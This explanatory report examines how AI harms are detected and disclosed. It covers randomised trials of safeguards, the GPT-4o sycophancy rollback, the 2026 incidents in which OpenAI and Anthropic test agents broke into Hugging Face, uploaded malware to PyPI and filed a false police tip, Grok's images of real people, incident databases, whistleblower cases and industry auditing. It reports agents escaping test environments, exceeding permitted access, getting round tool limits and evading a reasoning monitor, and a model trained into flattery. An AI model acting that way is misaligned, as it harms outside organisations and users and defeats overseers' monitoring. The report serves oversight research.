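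Despite their low accuracy, the alerts may still have helped patients. Tarabichi and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Timeliness of Antibiotic Administration*, randomly assigned 598 emergency patients in Cleveland to usual care or usual care plus Epic's alerts, which also went to a pharmacist. Patients in the alert group got antibiotics about 40 minutes sooner and spent more of the next 28 days alive and out of hospital. A fairly inaccurate model can therefore do some good if staff respond well to it, and a more accurate one might do none if staff ignore it, so the only way to tell whether a model helps is to compare what happens to patients with and without it.

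### Designs that companies could use now

A company can run an A/B test of how a new safeguard affects harm by releasing it gradually and choosing at random which users get it first. Nobody waits longer than they would in an ordinary gradual release, and the company can stop the test early if one group is clearly doing worse.

The main difficulty is the number of people. Suppose that hospitals treat 20 of every 100,000 users for self-harm in three months, and that a safeguard would reduce this to 16. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, each group needs:

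7.84 × (0.00020 + 0.00016) ÷ (0.00020 − 0.00016)² ≈ 1.8 million users

The 7.84 comes from the usual standards for statistical certainty. A small company could not run this trial. ChatGPT has more than a billion weekly users, so OpenAI could find enough people, but it would need a way to learn which of them went to hospital.

Releasing the safeguard region by region and comparing public hospital statistics would avoid tracking individuals, but it would rarely detect an effect. If the chatbot's users account for 2% of a region's self-harm admissions, cutting their admissions by a fifth lowers the regional total by only 0.4%. The alternative is to ask users for permission to link their accounts to their medical records. An independent body could match the records and give the company only the totals for each group. The company would then never see anyone's records and couldn't choose which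 injuries to count.

Another design uses the cut-offs companies already have. If a filter displays a helpline at a score of 0.70 or higher, users who score 0.71 see it and those who score 0.69 don't. The two groups are otherwise almost the same, so any jump in outcomes at the cut-off is probably due to the helpline. No one loses protection for the sake of the study. But the design measures the effect only on borderline cases, and the helpline may work differently for someone in obvious danger.

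A company should still repair a known fault, such as the missing crisis line, for everyone at once. Random assignment is much easier to defend when experts don't know which option is better. For example, they don't know how persistently a chatbot should urge a user to seek outside help after the user refuses. Companies already experiment on users when they choose one answer to such a question for everybody, but they do it without learning which answer is better.

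Even then, an ethics board outside the company should approve the trial and decide in advance when to stop it. The company would have to ask users for consent before any crisis, because a person in crisis can't weigh a consent form. Teenagers would also need a parent's agreement. Some of the people most at risk would refuse. Others might agree and then confide less, knowing that researchers could link what they write to their medical records.

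## What monitoring caught and missed in known incidents

Until companies run trials like these, outsiders learn most about a company's monitoring from incidents that become public. An incident is an event in which an AI system caused harm or acted outside its permitted limits. Useful questions about each one are who noticed it, how long that took, who told the public, what the company changed and whether anyone outside the company checked the change.

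### ChatGPT's flattering update

On April 24, 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. The new version flattered users, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first explanation.

OpenAI's longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), describes how the update came to be released. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial when tested alone. One of them used people's thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an extra reward in training. OpenAI thinks the changes together weakened the main training signal, which had limited flattery.

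| Check before release | What it showed |
|---|---|
| Automated tests of maths, coding, chat and personality | Generally good results |
| Live trial with a small number of users | The users seemed to like the new version |
| Hands-on sessions with expert testers | Some testers said the model "felt" slightly off |
| Safety tests that could block a release | Mostly about malicious users; no test for flattery |

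A few experts were uneasy about the update, but OpenAI released it because the users in the trial had liked it. OpenAI later called this "the wrong call".

The trial measured how much users liked the chatbot. Flattery can raise that measure, so a larger trial would have produced the same wrong result with more statistical confidence. OpenAI's trials also track usage patterns, and The New York Times reported in November 2025 that people in this trial had been more likely to return to the new version daily. In August 2025, OpenAI had written that it didn't measure ChatGPT's success by time spent, though it did pay attention to whether people came back.

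After two days of watching usage and feedback, OpenAI staff concluded on Sunday that the model was misbehaving. They changed its instructions late that night, which reduced much of the harm. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) reports that by then users, AI experts and former executives were complaining publicly. OpenAI's account doesn't separate what its own monitoring found from what users were already telling it.

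OpenAI also didn't announce the update in advance because it expected the change to be subtle, and its release notes gave too little detail about what had changed. The company promised to explain the known limitations of future updates, add tests for flattery, and let concerns about a model's behaviour block a launch even when the metrics look good.

OpenAI's account mentions no outside check on these commitments, but there is some evidence that the company has acted on them. In May 2025 OpenAI admitted that its research on emotional reliance was not yet part of its release process, and by October it was publishing results from a test for emotional reliance.

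### The break-ins of summer 2026

OpenAI took longer to notice the break-in at Hugging Face, learning of it only a week after it happened, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Hugging Face had publicly reported the break-in the week before OpenAI announced, on July 21, that its own models were responsible, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Models Breach Hugging Face During Cyber Evaluation*.

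Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, uses a talk that OpenAI gave at a security conference to reconstruct how the company learned who the attacker was. After an internal investigation, OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel some login credentials. Hugging Face told OpenAI that it had already cancelled them because the attacker had used them.

On July 4, before the break-in at Hugging Face, the agents' activity overloaded one of OpenAI's internal services and caused an outage. OpenAI cancelled the credentials the agents had obtained and repaired the flaw they had used, but this did not prevent the break-in. Sabin (2026) reports in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* that the company missed or failed to act on several such warnings. In the terms used earlier, the signals existed, but OpenAI failed at triage and diagnosis.

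By late July Hugging Face, the victim, had published a 23-page report on the hack, while OpenAI had offered seven bullet points (Forlini, 2026, *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*). OpenAI published its full technical report on August 26. On the same day METR and Redwood Research, another independent research group, released a 91-page analysis that OpenAI had requested.

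OpenAI asked them to examine only July 7 to 13. That week included many of the key events but left out the July 4 outage, the warnings before it and most of what the company did afterwards. The omitted events reveal the most about OpenAI's monitoring, and the public depends on the company's own report for them.

Anthropic began searching its own records on July 23, two days after OpenAI's announcement. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) describes the company's review of 141,006 test runs in which its models might have had internet access. Within a day, Anthropic had found three break-ins at three organisations, the earliest from April. It notified them on July 27 and told the public on July 30. The two organisations it had reached by then hadn't noticed anything.

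One safeguard outside Anthropic did work. In one of the three cases, a Claude model uploaded malicious software to PyPI, a public library of code. PyPI's security systems removed it after about an hour, but by then 15 systems had downloaded and run it. Neither Anthropic nor the firm that built the test connected the removal with Claude at the time.

Anthropic's earlier monitoring was unlikely to find the break-ins. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says that the company monitored some high-risk tests as they ran, but generally reviewed only a sample of the records afterwards. It doesn't give the size of the sample. Suppose it was 10%. The three incidents involved six runs, four of them against the same organisation, so the chances of including them were:

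- an incident with a single run: 10%
- the incident with four runs: 1 − 0.9⁴ = 34%
- at least one of the three incidents: 1 − 0.9⁶ = 47%
- all three: 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.34 = 0.3%

Even this assumes that the reviewer, which was software, would have recognised a break-in when it read one.

The July search also missed a fourth break-in, which happened in January. Staff found it in August, in a set of test runs the search had overlooked, while Anthropic was collecting records for METR to review. Anthropic then searched about 481 million records. A first scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude read those and found the same four incidents and no others as serious. The four incidents consisted of seven runs, or about one in 1.3 million of the records Claude read.

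Anthropic's explanation also changed. In July it described the break-ins as closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models, because the models had been told they were in a simulation and repeatedly wrote that they were. In September Anthropic wrote that it should not have relied so heavily on the models' stated beliefs. After further experiments, it concluded that the models had read the evidence in a biased way and acted recklessly. A company that discloses an incident within a week will sometimes get the cause wrong, and Anthropic corrected its account publicly. But the July report gave readers a more reassuring picture than Anthropic now does.

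By the end of August, Anthropic had added software that stops a test and alerts a person when a model tries to leave its test environment, and had set rules for the outside firms that run such tests. When Anthropic ran its monitors on the earlier incidents, the new live monitors reliably caught the behaviour. Another monitor, which reviews a model's reasoning after the event, missed the PyPI case because it treated the environment as simulated on the basis of that reasoning.

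Nobody outside Anthropic has yet published a check of these corrections. METR agreed to investigate the incidents, with access to staff and to records from beyond the period when the incidents occurred. The first agreement runs for eight weeks and can be extended.

In one case an outside tester found the problem first. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, ran 43 tests of Claude Mythos 5 with internet access deliberately switched on. In nine of them the model took unauthorised actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The institute disclosed this on August 4, and Anthropic published its assessment on October 23, alongside an independent report. The institute began introducing real-time monitoring that could stop a model partway through a test only after the incident, according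 to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026).

Freedman and Hadfield mention that Meta had also disclosed an incident by early August. In September, OpenAI and outside researchers reported more incidents, including the breach of an Australian government website and a case in which OpenAI's agents posted 53 images from ChatGPT users online. OpenAI had at first treated the Hugging Face case mainly as a security problem. In *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, it now attributes the break-in to models that turned to misaligned strategies when a task was hard.

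Routine monitoring had identified neither the Hugging Face break-in nor Anthropic's four when they happened.

### A false murder tip and twenty visa applications

On October 9, 2026, Anthropic reported another group of incidents, which it had found in its own tests and internal use. In Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), the company sorts them into four kinds:

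- running commands on a server by exploiting a basic flaw
- submitting sensitive forms on real websites
- getting at data that required a token or a fee
- using link-shortening services to get round limits on a web tool

Anthropic says the cases it has found had minimal effect on the world and were much less serious than the summer's break-ins. It didn't name the organisations involved, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems.

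The public learned of two of them anyway. On July 18 Claude Haiku 4.5, whose task was to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages, filled in a form about unsolved murders on a Philadelphia police site and indicated that it might have information about a killing. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the police did not know about this until Anthropic told them on October 7. They then found the tip in the site's records, where it had been marked as spam and not forwarded to them.

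*Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) reports that a model also submitted 20 visa applications through the State Department's website, one in May and 19 in August. The department processed none of them. Anthropic reported the applications to the department on October 8.

The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable". The exact delay was 81 days. The government says that Anthropic discovered the incidents in late September, so most of the delay came before anyone at the company knew, and perhaps one or two weeks came after. Better monitoring would shorten the time before discovery, while a legal deadline for reporting could shorten only the time after it.

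The two agencies also checked their own records and confirmed that nothing had come of the forms. Most of the summer's cases lacked such an outside check on how much harm had resulted, and nobody has publicly done one for the organisations that Anthropic didn't name.

Anthropic suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations and said that it was changing its training to make such behaviour less likely. The White House responded that AI companies must disclose incidents immediately and repair any harm, and that this was "not optional". Curi and her co-authors point out that the White House didn't say what would happen to a company that didn't comply.

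### Grok's images of real people

Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, also replies to posts on his social network, X. Around the start of 2026, users there asked it to edit photographs of real women, and some of children, to show them wearing bikinis or less. Grok posted the results publicly, where the women and other users could see them and complain, so the company did not need monitoring to notice the problem.

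On January 9, X limited Grok's image tools on the network to paying subscribers. Fewer people could then make such pictures, but subscribers still could. On January 14, X announced that Grok would no longer edit photographs of real people to show them in revealing clothing for any user, including subscribers.

Reuters reporters then tested Grok with photographs of themselves and their colleagues. After the restriction, Grok's public account on X had largely stopped producing sexualised images, but the separate Grok chatbot still produced them, sometimes after a reporter had told it that the person didn't consent. A journalist who tested only the public account would have thought xAI had solved the problem.

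| Case | Who noticed | Time until the company knew | Who told the public | What the company changed | Outside check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o update | Users and OpenAI | About three days | Users, then OpenAI | Restored the old version, promised new tests | None in OpenAI's account |
| Hugging Face break-in | Hugging Face | About a week | Hugging Face, then OpenAI | Repaired flaws; in September paused training of its most capable models | METR and Redwood, for one week of events |
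| Anthropic's four break-ins | Anthropic, after OpenAI's announcement | Up to seven months | Anthropic | Live monitoring, rules for outside testers | METR investigation agreed |
| Forms on government websites | Anthropic | Over two months for the false tip | Anthropic; police and State Department gave details | Suspended internet access in internal tests, changed training | Two agencies confirmed the lack of harm |
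| Grok's images | Victims and other users | Visible from the start | Victims and users | Limits on who could edit images, then on which images | Reuters found the fault in the chatbot |

The fastest corrections followed faults that many people could see. Faults that happened inside a test took from a week to seven months to detect. None of the outside checks in the table shows that a correction worked, and the Reuters test showed that one had not fully worked.

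### What companies do after an incident

A few famous cases may not be typical. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues, 2026) studied 9,705 entries in three public databases of AI incidents. An AI model read one news article for each entry and listed every action anyone took in response. It found at least one action in about 71% of the articles.

The researchers then sorted the actions into eight categories. Four came from an existing list of ways to reduce AI risk: governance, technical measures, operating procedures and transparency. The researchers added the other four because the old list didn't cover much of what the articles described:

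- correcting or restricting a system, as OpenAI did when it withdrew the GPT-4o update
- action by courts, police or regulators
- compensation and limits on sales
- avoidance and denial

| Database | Entries | Actions classified | Share in the four added categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | 1,200 | 4,218 | 36.9% |
| AIAAIC Repository | 1,478 | 4,500 | 37.1% |
| OECD AI Incidents Monitor | 7,027 | 15,276 | 41.9% |

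Avoidance and denial account for only 288 of the 23,994 classified actions, or 1.2%. A company enters this category if it publicly rejects responsibility or if a journalist reports that it stayed silent or delayed. Incidents that companies successfully hide produce no articles and so aren't counted, which means the low share doesn't show that companies are nearly always frank. The category also excludes companies that disputed technical claims while still fixing the problem.

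The same bias affects the other categories. Lawsuits and fines are public, while retraining, new filters and changes to monitoring mostly happen inside companies, as Popchanovska and her co-authors stress. They used the first article linked to each entry, and early articles often appear before the company has finished its repairs. Some incidents appear in more than one database, and they didn't remove the duplicates.

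The extraction looks fairly reliable. A second AI model compared 375 of the extracted statements with the original articles and judged 86.7% of them faithful. Most of the errors left out a qualification, such as that the company had only said it would act. These omissions matter because the study counts announcements and completed actions alike. The study also doesn't test whether any response reduced harm or prevented a repeat.

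### Why more reports may mean better monitoring

An incident reaches a public database only if somebody detects it and somebody discloses it:

reported incidents = actual incidents × share detected × share disclosed

Take two companies with invented numbers.

| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Actual incidents | 200 | 1,000 |
| Detected | 80%, or 160 | 10%, or 100 |
| Disclosed | 50% of those, or 80 | 20% of those, or 20 |

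Company A has had a fifth as many incidents as Company B but reports four times as many. A legislator who ranked the two by their reports would punish the safer company. The legislator couldn't discover the mistake from Company B's short list, because a lack of reports can mean either that nothing happened or that nobody looked.

Anthropic's public count of break-ins rose from zero to three on July 30, 2026, and to four on September 9. All four had happened before it started searching, so the count rose only because Anthropic had looked harder. It searched 481 million records for serious break-ins, and didn't discover the incidents in its October report until later that month.

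The number of incidents a company records also depends on how many tests it runs. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were examining tens of thousands of incidents in which models had behaved in ways outside evaluators would consider a problem. Many had not become public. Some may be alarming, but the total includes failed attempts and tests designed to provoke bad behaviour. Companies run hundreds of thousands of tests or more. In one adversarial set, where the model could finish the task only by leaving its test environment, Claude Opus 5.5 tried to leave in 1.5% of runs. At that rate, a company would record about 15,000 attempts in a million runs, and none if it never ran the test.

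Some kinds of incident are also much easier to detect than others. A break-in leaves traces on the victim's computers, and a false tip is recorded in a police database, but an AI response that omits a crisis line may leave nothing for outsiders to find. Incident databases therefore probably undercount harms of this kind relative to break-ins and offensive pictures.

The time from an incident to its detection is often more informative than the number of incidents, because running more tests doesn't automatically lengthen it. But it can still make a company look worse for investigating, because a company that searches its old records will report some very long delays, as Anthropic did, while one that never searches will report none. What prompted each discovery also matters. If routine monitoring finds most of a company's incidents before a victim, a journalist or a competitor's announcement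 does, that is good evidence that the monitoring works.

There is also a way to estimate how many incidents a company has missed, which ecologists use to count fish. Suppose two teams search the same records independently. The first finds 40 incidents and the second finds 30, of which 20 are on both lists. The second team found half of the first team's incidents, so it probably found about half of all of them:

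estimated total = 40 × 30 ÷ 20 = 60

The teams found 50 different incidents between them, which leaves about 10 that both missed.

Anthropic's two searches found three and then four break-ins, with three in common, so the formula gives an estimated total of 3 × 4 ÷ 3 = 4, which would mean none were missed. These numbers are far too small to rely on, and the searches weren't independent. Both used AI models to read records that Anthropic had kept, so they could easily have missed the same break-ins. A second search of the same records by outsiders using their own methods would give a much better estimate.

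## What people inside the companies report

A second search of a company's records may find missed incidents, but it rarely explains why nobody was looking for them. Employees may know the reason, for example that a manager dropped a test to meet a launch date or that nobody responded to a warning. Outsiders learn this through workshops, resignations, leaks and lawsuits, and the people who speak up are seldom typical of the workforce.

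### What practitioners told NIST

The broadest collection of practitioners' remarks comes from three workshops NIST held in April and May 2025. The six monitoring categories described earlier also came from these workshops. About 200 outside experts took part, along with staff from more than ten federal agencies. The hosts took notes but made no recordings, so the quotations are anonymous and not quite word for word. Two reviewers sorted the remarks by theme and separated gaps (neglected areas) from barriers (known obstacles) and open questions, though Rao and colleagues acknowledge that these overlap.

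On competitive pressure, participants described a "move fast and break things" attitude even in fields where mistakes have serious consequences. One said that customers have no reason to pay for monitoring unless they want it. Others complained that companies have little incentive to report incidents or worry about harm to people.

Participants also named two problems that can cause a company to fail even when its incentives are good. One is Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure becomes less reliable once people are under pressure to improve it. OpenAI ran into this when it trained GPT-4o partly on thumbs-up ratings. The other is the streetlight effect, the habit of searching where data are easy to get. For example, refusals are easier to count than responses that leave out a needed crisis line.

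The complaint about administrative burden doesn't involve a conflict of interest. One participant said that an organisation can take months to approve a field study, even one exempt from the full rules for research on people. This delay might make a company give up on studying how its chatbot affects users, even if it sincerely wants to know. But a trial involving people in distress needs an ethics review, so the paperwork can't simply be removed.

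Several participants mentioned the cost of monitoring, especially for AI agents that work on long tasks and wherever human reviewers are needed. One thought that monitoring must become cheaper or companies must accept paying more for it. Another warned that an organisation without enough AI experts could have blind spots and be overconfident.

None of the participants had a settled answer about who should do the monitoring. They asked who was responsible for repairing a fault and, if monitoring found something, "who can act on it?" If a small business builds a counselling app on another company's model, the model's developer can see the traffic and the business knows its users, but each may assume that the other is checking that the app provides the crisis line.

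These remarks are good evidence that the obstacles exist, but poor evidence of how common they are inside AI companies. Of the 157 people at the largest workshop, about 84 described themselves as academic researchers and about 39 as outside evaluators, though people could choose more than one role. Many were therefore describing companies they didn't work for. Rao and colleagues count the remarks in each monitoring category but not the people who raised each barrier, so a reader can't tell whether the pressure to move fast affects one company in ten or nine in ten.

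### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

Individual cases give more detail, though the people involved may disagree about what happened. On October 1, 2026, The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) describes their jobs. Korbak and Balesni had worked on OpenAI's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, and Korbak was also the technical contact for METR, which OpenAI had asked to examine the incident. Wang was a programme manager on the safety team.

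Neither side disputes that much. They disagree about whether the three broke OpenAI's rules and why the company dismissed them.

OpenAI says it dismissed them for a "breach of trust". According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the company said an investigation had found violations of clear policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". OpenAI told Forlini it had found a pattern of misconduct involving a number of violations. It did not connect the dismissals with METR or Hugging Face, and did not publish the details.

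The three gave their own account on October 8 in an open letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies. Korbak, Wang and Balesni, in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, write that they never believed they had dealt with outsiders beyond what their jobs required. Their explanations differ:

- Korbak says OpenAI told him, but did not put in writing, that the reason was the way he had communicated with METR. He replies that talking to METR was his job, and that OpenAI was still writing its policies for the investigation while he was working on it.
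- Wang says the stated reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. OpenAI had given her that access for recruiting, and she had asked for its removal. She opened one sensitive message by accident and reported it within minutes.
- Balesni was working with other companies on commitments to keep AI models possible to monitor. He says that he removed sensitive details before sharing material and kept his managers informed. He believes OpenAI dismissed all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests.

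Constantin (2026) writes in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* that OpenAI reportedly checked the researchers' personal phones and found disappearing messages switched on in their Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then at Redwood Research. The researchers deny ever giving OpenAI's confidential information to anyone outside the company. Many people use disappearing messages for ordinary privacy, but in this case the setting may have deleted the evidence that could have settled whether the researchers shared confidential information.

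Both accounts could be partly true. Korbak might have told METR more than a new rule allowed while honestly believing that the investigation required it. OpenAI has a legitimate reason not to let employees decide what is confidential, since a leaked security detail could help an attacker. For legal reasons, employers also often say little about dismissals. Still, OpenAI is asking the public to accept its conclusion without seeing the rules or the evidence, while the researchers have their reputations to defend.

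Whatever OpenAI's motive, other employees can see that it dismissed the person who dealt with its outside evaluator, and they don't know exactly what he did wrong. The cautious response is to tell evaluators less. Korbak and his co-authors say that former colleagues have become afraid to speak, but they give no numbers and were no longer there to observe it. They ask OpenAI to state clearly how employees may work with outside safety groups, which would help even if every dismissal was justified.

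They also fear OpenAI will use the dismissals as a reason to give outside evaluators less access. On September 12, its chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised them continued access like an employee's.

### Warnings before the break-in

Twenty Democratic members of the House of Representatives responded to the case on October 29. According to Constantin, they asked Altman to answer 11 sets of questions by November 13 and to promise not to dismiss staff who share safety information.

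In their letter, the lawmakers also write that months before the Hugging Face break-in, two employees told executives that OpenAI wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during testing. The executives replied that the tests had to move quickly so that the models could ship on time. The lawmakers took this account second-hand from The New York Times. They add that OpenAI didn't mention the warnings when it answered an earlier letter from one of them in August.

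If the report is accurate, it is unusually direct evidence that competitive pressure weakened a safeguard. Unlike the technical signs that OpenAI missed, the employees' warning was about the monitoring itself and came early enough for the company to improve it.

OpenAI has since built new monitors. According to Constantin, they flagged the activity more than 30 hours ahead when OpenAI ran them on records of the break-in. OpenAI already knew what had happened, so the monitors may do less well on an unfamiliar attack. But the result suggests that it was possible to close the gap the employees described.

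### People who resigned

Complaints that OpenAI discourages uncomfortable research predate the 2026 dismissals. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former employee, told Fortune (2024) of a "chilling effect" on people trying to publish research about the risks of artificial general intelligence. He also thought communications and lobbying staff had gained influence over what was appropriate to publish. OpenAI did not respond to the magazine's request for comment.

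David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had resigned by early October 2026 and called the company's culture "broken", Digital Market Reports wrote that month. OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and slows down when necessary. Robinson's complaint matters because outsiders rely on the reports he oversaw, but a judgement about culture is hard to check. It would be more useful with examples of what somebody had removed from a report or declined to test.

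Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter that month reported Coxon's warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. The warning is partly a forecast, and employees' inside knowledge is better evidence of their company's recent conduct than of the future. The same newsletter reported that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the risk of extinction within a decade above 10% but considered current models low-risk. Hubinger stayed at Anthropic, so serious concern about AI does not always lead employees to resign.

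The number of resignations is a poor measure of how many employees are worried, because it also depends on how much they would lose by leaving. People who own valuable shares, need the company to sponsor a visa or expect to work in the same small industry may stay quiet. A company whose staff are afraid to speak up could therefore have fewer public critics than one whose staff feel free to argue.

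People who give up a well-paid job over safety probably believe what they say, but they could still be wrong about the company. Their statements are most useful when they include details that others can check, such as a date, a cancelled test or the name of a document. Finding out how common the problems are would require asking everyone the same questions. For example, an outside body could ask all safety staff at several companies whether a manager had told them to delay or drop a test in the past year. It would have to keep the answers anonymous and report how many people refused to reply, since those with the most to fear might be the least likely to take part.

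### Meta's halted research

Lawsuits can expose internal research that no employee has made public. In November 2025 Reuters reported on a court filing by American school districts suing Meta and other social media companies. The filing describes a 2020 study called Project Mercury, which Meta's researchers conducted with the survey firm Nielsen. People who stopped using Facebook for a week reported feeling less depressed, anxious and lonely, and comparing themselves with others less.

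According to the filing, Meta then stopped further work and internally blamed the results on negative media coverage of the company. Some of its researchers privately defended the findings. One employee worried that by keeping quiet, Meta would be acting like tobacco companies that knew cigarettes were harmful.

Meta answered that it had stopped the study because the method was flawed, and that it had worked for years to make its products safer. The objection to the method has some basis, because people who give up Facebook know they have done so, and those who expect to feel better may report that they do. The filing is also one side's argument, and the school districts' lawyers chose which documents to quote.

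But a flawed first study is usually a reason to run a better one, and few organisations have more potential participants than Meta. If the filing describes events correctly, Meta had a result that threatened its main product and chose not to find out whether it was true. This would fit the economic models' prediction that companies will avoid investigating, although Meta had already run one study.

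The public learned of the study about five years later, through a lawsuit. The school districts are now using Meta's research against the company, as Colorado used Coors's review of its own emissions against Coors.

### Protection for staff who speak up

An employee with a concern can usually raise it first through internal reporting channels, like those at OpenAI and Anthropic. These channels are fast and protect confidential information, but the company still decides what to do with the complaint.

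California's SB 53 prohibits developers of frontier models from retaliating against a covered employee who reports a violation of the act or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. The employee may report to the state's Attorney General, a federal authority, a superior or a colleague with the power to investigate. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel, send monthly updates to anyone who reports through it, and inform their officers and directors every quarter.

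If a case goes to court, the employee must first show that the report probably contributed to the dismissal or other punishment. The company must then prove, to a higher standard, that it would have done the same anyway for legitimate reasons. This helps employees because the company holds most of the evidence about its own motives.

The protection is narrow in three ways. It covers only employees whose job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, so another engineer who discovers a danger may not qualify. The list of people an employee may report to does not include journalists or outside evaluators, so talking to METR would not by itself be a protected disclosure. The missing crisis line would not count as a catastrophic risk, so someone who reported it would have to rely on other laws, such as California's general protection for employees who report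 suspected legal violations to the authorities.

Confidentiality agreements can silence people who have done nothing wrong. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing staff to agree not to criticise it, and those who refused risked losing their vested shares. After press reports, the company said it would not take anyone's shares and released most former employees from the agreement. SB 53 now forbids frontier developers from making or enforcing contracts that prevent the disclosures it protects. Companies can still use ordinary confidentiality agreements to protect trade secrets, so an employee who warns the public instead of the Attorney General takes a much greater legal risk.

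From 2027, the Attorney General must publish an anonymised yearly summary of reports from covered employees. As with incident reports, a rise in the first few years would not necessarily mean that more is going wrong.

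## Self-regulation and paid auditors in other industries

Employees can explain why one company ignored a warning, but they can't show whether self-regulation usually works. Older industries offer better evidence of that. Researchers there can measure the harm, or something close to it, and compare firms that joined a scheme with similar firms that didn't, neither of which is usually possible in AI.

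### Auditors who depend on the factory

The clearest evidence on paid auditors comes from Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. Since 1996 a court order has required many highly polluting plants there to hire an auditor, who visits three times a year, measures emissions and reports to the plant and the state's pollution regulator. An audit firm could work for the same plant for at most three years in a row and could lose its licence for filing false reports, but the plant still chose and paid the auditor. Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees ($480) for an audit, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000, so some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

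Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different arrangement. They studied 473 plants and randomly picked about half for a new system, which ran for two years:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees.
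3. Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random fifth of the auditors' measurements without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
4. In the second year, the fee depended on how closely the auditor's readings matched the engineers'. The least accurate quarter of auditors got 35,000 rupees per audit and the most accurate half got 52,500.

The other plants kept the old system. Towards the end of the second year, engineers also took measurements at some of these plants, which the auditors didn't know might happen. The researchers could then compare the auditors' reports with actual emissions under both systems.

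| | Plant hires the auditor | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Readings within the legal limit, according to the engineers | 55.7% | 61.5% |
| Readings within the legal limit, according to the auditors | 84.5% | 66.9% |
| Difference | 28.8 points | 5.4 points |

The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Under the old one, auditors tended to choose figures that wouldn't attract attention. For fine particles in smoke, 73% of their readings fell between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% of the engineers' readings at the same plants.

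In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more violations at the plants under the new system, so better auditors can't explain the improvement. Under the old system, auditors had a reason to be lenient because a plant could hire a different firm next time.

About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured emissions at plants in both groups and found that pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new system. A standard deviation measures how widely readings usually spread. For one common measure of water pollution, a fall of that size would be about 43 milligrams per litre, compared with an average of 191 and a limit of 30. The fall came almost entirely from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limit barely changed. This fits the way the regulator punished violations. It issued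 a closure warning or had the power cut off in more than 70% of cases where a plant exceeded the limit more than tenfold, but in fewer than 10% of cases just above the limit.

The size of the effect on pollution is less certain than that of the effect on reports. It depends partly on a few extreme readings, and capping the highest 1% of readings reduces the estimate to 0.11. Duflo and colleagues argue that these readings are genuine, because the same plants had polluted heavily before. The experiment also lasted only two years, and the engineers might eventually have begun to collude with the auditors.

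Because the researchers changed several things together, nobody can tell how much each one contributed. The accuracy bonus may have mattered, since reported pollution jumped when it began, but the researchers didn't assign the bonus at random. They argue that each change depends on the others. Without checks, an auditor could keep the higher fee and invent the figures. Checks alone would do little if plants could still choose a lenient auditor, and randomly assigning auditors would do little if the fee didn't cover the cost of taking measurements.

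An AI company that picks and pays its own auditor creates the same conflict of interest that this package addressed. But learning how an AI company works takes much longer than sampling smoke, so reassigning auditors every year would waste a lot of effort. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments for complex cases, such as financial audits.

### The chemical industry's promise

In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The American chemical industry's trade association responded in 1989 with Responsible Care, a programme that all its members had to join. It contained more than 100 management practices, but let each company set its own targets for pollution. Companies graded their own progress, and their chief executives signed the results. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist",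 and by 2000 the association had never expelled a member for failing to comply.

Companies chose whether to belong to the association, so researchers can't simply compare members with non-members. The programme will look worse than it is if dirty companies join because they need a better reputation, and better than it is if companies join because they were already cleaning up.

King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, studied 3,606 plants from 1987 to 1996, using emissions reports that the law requires. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity and compared each plant with others of similar size in the same line of business. Dirtier companies did turn out to be likelier to join. The researchers therefore looked at how fast companies improved, and dealt with the choice to join in two ways:

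- They adjusted for differences they could measure, such as a company's size and earlier emissions. On this test, members improved more slowly than non-members.
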